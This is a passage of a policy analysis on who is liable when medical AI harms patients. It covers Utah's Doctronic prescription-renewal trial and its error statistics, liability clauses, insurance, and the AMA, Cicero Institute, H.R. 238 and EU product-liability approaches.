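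If physicians review 250 renewals in one group of medicines and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, each renewal has a 98.8% chance of being free of serious error, so the chance that all 250 would be is 0.988 multiplied by itself 250 times, or about 5%. The review therefore rules out rates above 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit.

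If the AI later issued 100,000 renewals, a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors. Reviewing another 1,000 cases without finding a serious error would lower the limit to about 0.24%, or 240 errors. This is the main statistical argument for phase two, though patients in those 1,000 cases would receive their medicines before the review.

The limit can be much higher for a single drug. The drug list puts apixaban in the same class as aspirin. If 250 clean cases included only 20 apixaban renewals, the rate of serious errors for apixaban could still be as high as about 14%. It would make more sense to set a minimum number of cases for each of the riskier drugs.

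All of this assumes that physicians recognise every serious error, but they may miss some if the AI has gathered too little information. It also leaves out how often physicians make serious errors when they renew prescriptions themselves. An AI with an error rate of 0.5% would be an improvement if the physicians' rate were 1%, but 250 cases are far too few to distinguish between those rates.

### The medical board's objections

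The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in its letter of 20 April that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a physician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared and whether the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years. The board also complained that it had heard about the trial only after the service was live. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told reporters the message had been that "you don't have a say in it".

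The state refused to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day that the service already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. That is a good defence of phase one, but the board was mainly worried about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing every renewal. The state also said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, which could be true even if the state did not consult the board.

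Later events suggest that the board had a point. Clinical experts had removed some risky drugs from the list before the launch, but flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, stayed on it. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the memo of 6 May proposed removing it, and the state has since done so. The state has also removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. For blood thinners, the memo proposed that the AI ask specifically about signs of bleeding and escalate the case if the patient reports any.

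The memo's harder question was whether the AI should have to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not whether their kidneys are failing or a hospital recently told them to stop taking one. Yet requiring a full record would exclude some of the patients who need the service most. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. As a compromise, the office recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, while letting patients decline both.

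The office also argued that ordinary renewals are less careful than the board implied in its letter. Clinics often approve them from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in Utah can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. This fairly answers anyone who compares the AI with an ideal physician, but a pharmacist may know the patient. The office also concedes in its memo that missing records matter most in long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic treats.

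The patient's usual doctor may not catch a mistake either. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber when it renews a prescription. The doctor can find the renewal only by checking Surescripts.

### Who would compensate an injured patient in Utah

The agreement did not change patients' legal remedies, but Doctronic's terms of service included limits on them. According to the memo, users had to accept a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026), so the cap would almost always have been $200.

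If a court had enforced the cap, a patient whose bleed cost $100,000 in treatment and lost wages would have been $99,800 short. The court might well have refused, but the patient would have had to contest the terms before arguing that the renewal was negligent. The office proposed removing both clauses for AI renewals. Its FAQ now states that companies in the trials may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

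Each company must also insure itself against malpractice claims involving AI or set aside its own money to pay them. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. Insurance is safer for patients than a company's own reserves, because a start-up that causes many injuries at once could run out of money.

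Suppose an injury cost $500,000 on average. Even if the entire $4 fee went to claims, it would cover the cost only if the AI caused fewer than one such injury in 125,000 renewals. Many injured patients never sue, so the insurer's actual costs would be lower. But 250 cases, or even several thousand, are too few to show whether the risk is that small, so an insurer has to set its price largely by judgement.

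A physician's name also appears on every prescription. According to the FAQ, these physicians are responsible for what the AI does, and "the licensing standards that apply to them are untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, in which the licensing division promised not to discipline Doctronic's physicians merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal, if they had no direct contact with the patient.

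In phase one, the physician has reviewed the case. From phase two on, the AI will send out prescriptions under the name of a physician who has not yet seen them and, in phase three, usually never will. The state has largely protected that physician from discipline, but an injured patient can still sue. The physician would then be close to Elish's "moral crumple zone", answering for a decision they had no chance to stop. The company's insurance may pay the claim, but the lawsuit can still damage the physician's reputation.

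### Utah's newer trials

Doctronic's trial has not yet reached phase two, but Utah has already approved others. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI can issue first prescriptions for acne creams, not just renewals. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues them on its own and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

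Starting a treatment is a bigger clinical step than renewing one, but not always more dangerous. An unsuitable acne cream will probably irritate the skin, and the patient can stop using it, whereas unsuitably renewing a blood thinner can kill. The trial also excludes severe acne, pregnant patients and anyone under 18.

For trials of this kind, the FAQ requires physicians to agree with the AI at least 95% of the time before they stop approving prescriptions in advance. Doctronic would fail that test if only the first physician's judgement counted (91% agreement), but would pass if agreement from either of two physicians were enough (97%).

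It is less clear whether these services need federal approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that the FDA should have reviewed. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic trial, according to the Associated Press, but this does not settle the legal question.

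Doctronic's status in late 2026 is uncertain. In July the company expected to move to automated renewals soon, but Fierce Healthcare found it still in phase one about a month later. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October. Utah can extend it, but the state's FAQ does not record an extension or a move to phase two. On 24 November the state published a draft law on clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a company would be legally responsible as a health care provider under the draft and could not use the law as a defense against malpractice claims.

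### Eye tests and prescriptions compared

| | LumineticsCore | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect one disease in photographs | Decide whether a patient should continue any of about 190 medicines |
| Testing before launch | Trial with 900 people, which the FDA reviewed | Company study of 500 urgent-care consultations |
| Who sees a physician | Patients with a positive result | Nobody in person, but a physician reviews every renewal in phase one |
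| If the AI wrongly finds no problem | The disease may progress until the next test, usually a year later | The patient may take an unsuitable medicine for up to 90 days |
| Who stands behind the decision | The maker, with malpractice insurance | The company, with insurance or its own money, and a named physician |

The evidence for the eye test is much stronger than for Doctronic's AI, partly because the test's task is narrow. An expert can grade the same retina and check whether the software was right. In Doctronic's study of urgent care, the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. But people in urgent care usually have a new complaint, so the study did not test how safely the AI renews long-term medicines. Doctronic's founders also co-wrote the study.

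Sight lost to retinopathy is often permanent, but a patient whose case is missed usually has time for another test before losing it. The harm from wrongly renewing a prescription varies more, depending on the drug. Another month of allergy tablets will rarely matter, while a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed within days. Refusing a renewal can also be dangerous, because a patient who stops taking a blood thinner may have a stroke. Referring every doubtful case to a physician is therefore safe only if the physician responds before the patient's tablets run out.

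A patient harmed by the Utah service may have an easier claim than one whose retinopathy the software missed, even though the evidence behind the Utah service is weaker. Courts are used to deciding whether a competent physician would have renewed a prescription, and the Utah prescription carries a physician's name. The maker of the retinopathy software is willing to accept liability, but the patient would still have to persuade a court to decide what counts as negligence when software makes the mistake.

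## How could liability move from physicians to companies?

EU rules due to apply from 9 December 2026 will make medical software companies easier to sue. A patient harmed by defective software will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving that anyone was careless. Some US proposals would go further, but none of the main ones has become law.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to protect physicians who use AI as intended and to require AI companies to carry insurance. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill under which states would license companies to treat patients with AI, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). H.R. 238, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs.

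| Proposal | Who would be liable | On what standard | Who must insure | What happens to the physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA framework and policy | Whoever could have prevented the harm | Each party answers for what it controls | AI companies | Protected after using AI as intended |
| Cicero Institute's model bill | The licensed company | Negligence, with a cap on some damages at first | The company | The company's medical director is not automatically liable |
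| H.R. 238 | Left to state law | Left to state law | Nobody | No change |
| EU directive | The software's maker | Strict liability for defects | Nobody, though device rules require makers to have financial cover | Still liable for negligence |

### The AMA's division of responsibility

In a brief released on 29 October 2026, the AMA divided responsibility according to what each party could decide, know and prevent. Nonalgorithmic explains that developers would be responsible for what they build, health systems for how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much is outside their control.

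Suppose an AI that monitors patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often misses it in those who take steroids, because steroids can hide a fever. If the developer knew this and told nobody, it would be responsible for a missed case. If it warned the hospital, but the hospital still used the AI on a ward full of such patients, the hospital would be responsible. A physician would also be responsible if they knew of the warning and saw that a patient on steroids looked very ill, but still relied on the AI's all-clear. Real cases will often involve all three parties.

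Contracts can undo this division. Under an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. For example, a hospital might have to repay a developer the $1 million the developer paid an injured patient. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets such clauses in vendors' contracts.

The AMA's November policy calls for state and federal laws to put this into effect. Bettelheim reports that under these laws, AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers or vendors that make physicians use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

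The AMA took its position on autonomous AI much earlier. AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution drafted by a member, reprints a 2019 policy that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must insure themselves. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye test LumineticsCore, welcomed the AMA's recommendations in *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*. The company already accepted liability, so a rule requiring its competitors to do the same would cost it little.

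The case for protecting physicians is weaker when AI only assists them, because they still make the final decision. Existing AMA policy would protect them only if they did not know, and had no reason to know, of concerns about a product's quality or safety. A physician who ignored a recall notice would get no protection. It is less clear how much physicians should have to find out for themselves. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* supports a ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms but objects to a federal rule that makes physicians liable if they do not make "reasonable efforts" to detect it.

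The AMA also wants physicians, with few exceptions, to be able to override an AI's output if they could do the task without it. In November it added that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, according to the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. These positions are consistent with protecting physicians from liability only for errors they had no real chance to catch. Broader protection would give physicians the final say without making them answer for how they use it.

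### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute's AI Clinical Services Act would give a company much the same legal position as a clinician. Version 2.1, published on 25 September 2026, covers "fully autonomous" AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a human supervising each case. A patient who relied on the service would have a provider-patient relationship with it, which normally creates a duty of care. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would also shift responsibility from licensed individuals to companies, though only for drones without passengers.

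A new company would start with a two-year provisional licence. In the January version, Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026), the state has 30 days to check that an application is complete, then 90 days to decide. Nonalgorithmic reports that under version 2.1, if the state hasn't decided after 90 days, the company automatically receives a provisional licence if it swears that it meets the requirements. To get a full licence, its AI must perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

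The August version of the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would require the company to carry malpractice cover equivalent to a clinician's and to post a bond, a guarantee that pays if the company cannot. The bond matters because a start-up may have few assets besides its software.

During the provisional period, when there is least evidence that the AI is safe, the bill also caps non-economic damages, which compensate for losses such as pain or blindness rather than bills and wages. With a cap of $250,000, for example, a retired woman with $50,000 in medical bills and $1 million in non-economic losses would receive $300,000 instead of $1.05 million. A 40-year-old with the same injury could also claim decades of lost earnings in full, so the cap would hurt retired people and children most. The January version adds a "safe harbor" from liability for companies that substantially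 comply with the rules of the trial.

Each company would name a physician as medical director. That physician would not automatically be professionally liable for what the AI does, but could presumably still be liable for their own mistakes, such as approving a dangerous protocol. This arrangement is fairer than putting a physician's name on prescriptions they have never seen.

Legislators introduced earlier versions of the model bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. The Iowa bill defined a "clinical AI service" in almost the same words as the model bill. A member of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of conservative state legislators and businesses that circulates model laws, has since submitted a draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for ALEC's task forces to debate. So similar bills may well appear in other states in 2027.

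### Bills in Congress

At least one bill in Congress would license AI to prescribe, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. US law requires a licensed practitioner's prescription for many drugs. H.R. 238, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner if a state authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the technology.

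The Cicero bill could provide the state authorization. H.R. 238 would also require FDA authorization, the need for which is disputed in Utah. Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar Without* reports that Utah and Doctronic consider prescribing a matter for state licensing, although FDA guidance suggests that the software is a medical device.

H.R. 238 does not specify who would compensate a patient for a wrong prescription, or require anyone to insure against one. A state could therefore authorise AI to prescribe before its courts had decided who is liable. Schweikert introduced a similar bill in 2023 that did not pass, and H.R. 238 will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

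### The EU's new product liability directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces EU rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, including AI, regardless of how the company supplies it. A hospital that develops AI for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

Patients still have to prove that the software was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. But the directive makes this easier. Suppose an AI reports a man's chest X-ray as normal although it shows a tumour. If he presents a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of how the software handled his X-ray. The court presumes that the software was defective if the maker refuses, or if the software did not meet mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctioned.

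An injured patient may have the evidence and still be unable to explain what went wrong inside the AI. If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that the AI was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The maker can then try to prove otherwise.

Makers remain responsible for defects that their updates introduce. But as with the retinopathy test, a missed case does not by itself prove a defect, especially if the maker disclosed the software's error rate. Makers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

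The physician remains liable for negligence under national law, but a physician's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. If the software's defect and a radiologist's carelessness together cost the man €300,000, he can claim all of it from the maker, which may then try to recover a share from the radiologist or hospital. The directive doesn't require makers to buy insurance, but separate EU rules on medical devices require them to have enough financial cover for their potential liability.

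Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government, for example, approved a draft law in December 2025. Delays matter because a patient generally cannot rely on a directive alone to sue a private company. The new rules apply only to products that companies put on the market or into service after that 2026 date, so claims over AI that hospitals already use will mostly follow the old law, unless the maker has since changed the product substantially.

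A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped patients who sue for negligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a hospital's breach of its duty to supervise an AI led to the AI's error. Patients must now prove that link under national rules, which may be hard if nobody can tell what a competent supervisor would have noticed. Suing the software's maker will therefore often be easier than suing the hospital that used it badly.

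### Hospitals against AI developers

In the United States, whether liability moves to companies may depend largely on contracts. Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control clinical agents and be responsible for them. An agent is AI that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as ordering a blood test, reading the result and changing a dose. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, reports Anderson's view that health care providers are still the liable party in most states. Hospitals also worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

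Doctronic bought malpractice insurance for its trial in Utah, and Anderson sees this as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some of the liability. One company's purchase is weak evidence of a trend, especially since Utah requires companies in its trials to carry insurance or set money aside.

According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI performs, because its flaws can be hard to see from outside. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. The group opposes monitoring after sale if the extra work doesn't reflect a product's risk.

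Neither the hospital nor the developer can monitor AI well alone. A hospital can find out that a patient the AI sent home had a heart attack the next day. The developer may not hear about this, but it could spot the same error across 50 hospitals if they all reported such cases. A sensible contract would require the hospital to report outcomes and the developer to look for patterns in them. Large hospital chains may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small clinic will probably have to accept whatever the developer offers.

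When an AI harms a patient, those involved may all blame one another. According to Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote a report on the subject, said patients may struggle to find out how an AI works, suggest a safer design or prove that the AI caused the harm. The companies and hospitals they sue may also have shifted liability between themselves by contract.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, is more optimistic. He told Bettelheim that courts are holding companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. There are too few medical rulings to show such a trend in medicine, though it may exist for AI in general. In the Alabama heart-screening case, the developer defeated the negligence claim.

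### Can companies prevent more harm than physicians?

The best argument for company liability is that a developer can correct an error for every patient at once. If an AI overlooks a dangerous combination of medicines, one update may fix the problem everywhere, while a physician can catch the mistake only in their own patients. The developer can also spread the cost of injuries over all its customers.

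How much a company has to gain from preventing errors depends on the legal standard. As a hypothetical example, imagine that an AI's errors seriously injure 10 in every 100,000 patients, compared with 30 for physicians, and that each injury costs $500,000. A careful physician would have avoided six of the AI's ten errors. If every injured patient claimed, the company's costs would be:

| Standard | Injuries the company pays for | Cost per patient treated |
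|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for every injury that an error causes | 10 | $50 |
| Negligence, if a careful physician would have avoided this error | 6 | $30 |
| Negligence, only if the AI is less safe than physicians overall | 0 | $0 |

The last standard would leave all ten patients without compensation because the AI had treated other people well. It would also give the company no financial reason to improve an AI that was already safer than physicians. Strict liability gives companies the strongest reason to improve. But if physicians pay only for negligence while AI companies pay for every error, the safer service could cost more, and some patients would choose the more dangerous one.

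I think the middle standard is the best starting point for AI that replaces a physician, because patients would keep the protection they have now. This standard would not cover every error, and courts would sometimes struggle to decide what a careful physician would have done. The Cicero bill compares an AI with a prudent human when the company applies for a full licence. Courts should not take that licence as proof that the AI treated a particular patient properly.

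Company liability could also make AI too cautious. A company that pays for wrong approvals but not for unnecessary escalations has a reason to pass more cases to physicians. Patients would then wait longer, and the physicians would become liable for those cases.

The developer is also not always the party best able to prevent harm. It may have no way to stop a hospital from using an adult dosing program on children, or to know about a medicine that a patient did not mention. If the developer had to pay for every injury, the hospital would have less reason to train its staff. The AMA's approach handles this better than always holding the developer liable, but it gives the parties more to argue about in court.

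### Would protected physicians take less care?

Some fear that physicians will stop checking AI if they can't be sued for its mistakes. The US military provides some indirect evidence, because service members long could not sue over their treatment at military hospitals, while family members treated there could. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, found that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

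That suggests fear of lawsuits leads to some unnecessary treatment, and that physicians have other reasons to be careful. But the study is not about AI. Physicians who treat a patient themselves usually see what happens next, but those who approve an AI's results all day may never learn which ones were wrong, so the threat of a lawsuit could matter more in that kind of work.

Mock jurors already tend to judge physicians harshly for overruling an AI that was right. A law that protected physicians when they followed the AI but not when they overruled it would give them even more reason to go along with advice they doubted. Legislators could avoid this by protecting both choices, provided that the physician had examined the patient's case and recorded the reasons for the decision.

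### Does licensing software widen access or lower standards?

The Cicero Institute argues in *The AI Clinical Services Act* that licensed AI could take over routine diagnosis and screening in places with too few doctors. People already use unregulated health apps, which offer no malpractice cover if the advice is wrong. The institute also argues that insurers cannot pay an unlicensed AI service, so companies sell to patients who can pay cash, which excludes the poor. The bill would stop insurers from refusing to pay for necessary care just because a licensed AI company provided it.

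These are good reasons to require some kind of licence, but they do not justify every part of the bill. The automatic licence is the weakest part. A company's sworn statement about its AI does not show how the AI performs. A small health department that received 20 applications in the same month might miss the deadline for several of them, and untested products would then reach patients. A state could avoid this by refunding the company's fee when the department misses the 90-day deadline, instead of granting the licence automatically.

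The bill also makes it hard to tighten the rules later. In the January version, an 11-member board would regulate AI providers. The governor could remove any member at any time, and only one member had to be a physician. A rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds majority of eight votes, so any four members could block it. Version 2.1 keeps the two-thirds requirement and stops other licensing boards from restricting the use of the providers' services.

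The Cicero Institute presents this as protection against professions that want to keep out competitors. That is a real risk, since physicians and nurses would lose work to a successful AI. But as Nonalgorithmic points out, the bill's cap on damages and its rules on insurance payments benefit AI companies just as clearly. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union that also represents health workers, reports in *Healthcare workers warn* that nurses and physicians fear the bill would weaken protections for patients.

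Some academics would license AI under stricter conditions. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a scheme in which an AI would retake updated tests every year and report its clinical results to a board. Hospitals would check it locally and could switch it off if it fell below their thresholds. Another team wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to issue national licences. A national office could afford experts that a small state could not, but a mistaken approval would affect the whole country.

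The AMA also uses "licensure" in a framework it published on 13 October, where it means permission for an AI system to do a defined clinical job, not a licence to practise medicine. A regulator could then approve an AI to renew blood pressure pills without deciding whether it can diagnose chest pain. The Cicero bill also grades AI by its independence and the urgency of the patient's condition, so the two approaches may differ less in practice than their supporters suggest. They differ more in who holds the licence and how easily a regulator can revoke it.

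### Paying patients without finding fault

A government could also compensate patients from a fund, regardless of who was to blame. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries in this way since 1974, including injuries caused by medical treatment. In return, injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. The United States has a narrower fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

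A fund can pay sooner because nobody has to prove negligence or find a defect in the software, but it still has to decide what caused the injury. Claims to the US vaccine fund have often taken years, partly because families and the government disagree about whether the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund would face the same problem with missed diagnoses. If an AI missed a cancer in March and a physician found it in September, the fund would have to decide how much harm the six-month delay had caused.

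Funds may also do less to deter carelessness. Suppose two companies each treat a million patients a year, and one company's AI injures 5 people while the other's injures 50, at an average cost of $200,000 per injury. The fund needs $11 million. If it charges both companies the same fee of $5.50 per patient, each pays $5.5 million, even though the safer company's injuries cost $1 million and the other's cost $10 million.

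The fund could instead base each company's fee on its record, charging one company $1 per patient and the other $10. That would restore most of the incentive, but only if there were enough injuries to compare. If one company had caused one injury and the other had caused three, the difference could easily be chance. A fund could also pay the patient first and then recover the money from any company that had hidden a known defect or broken safety rules. The patient would not have to wait for that dispute to end, and the company would still have a reason to be careful.
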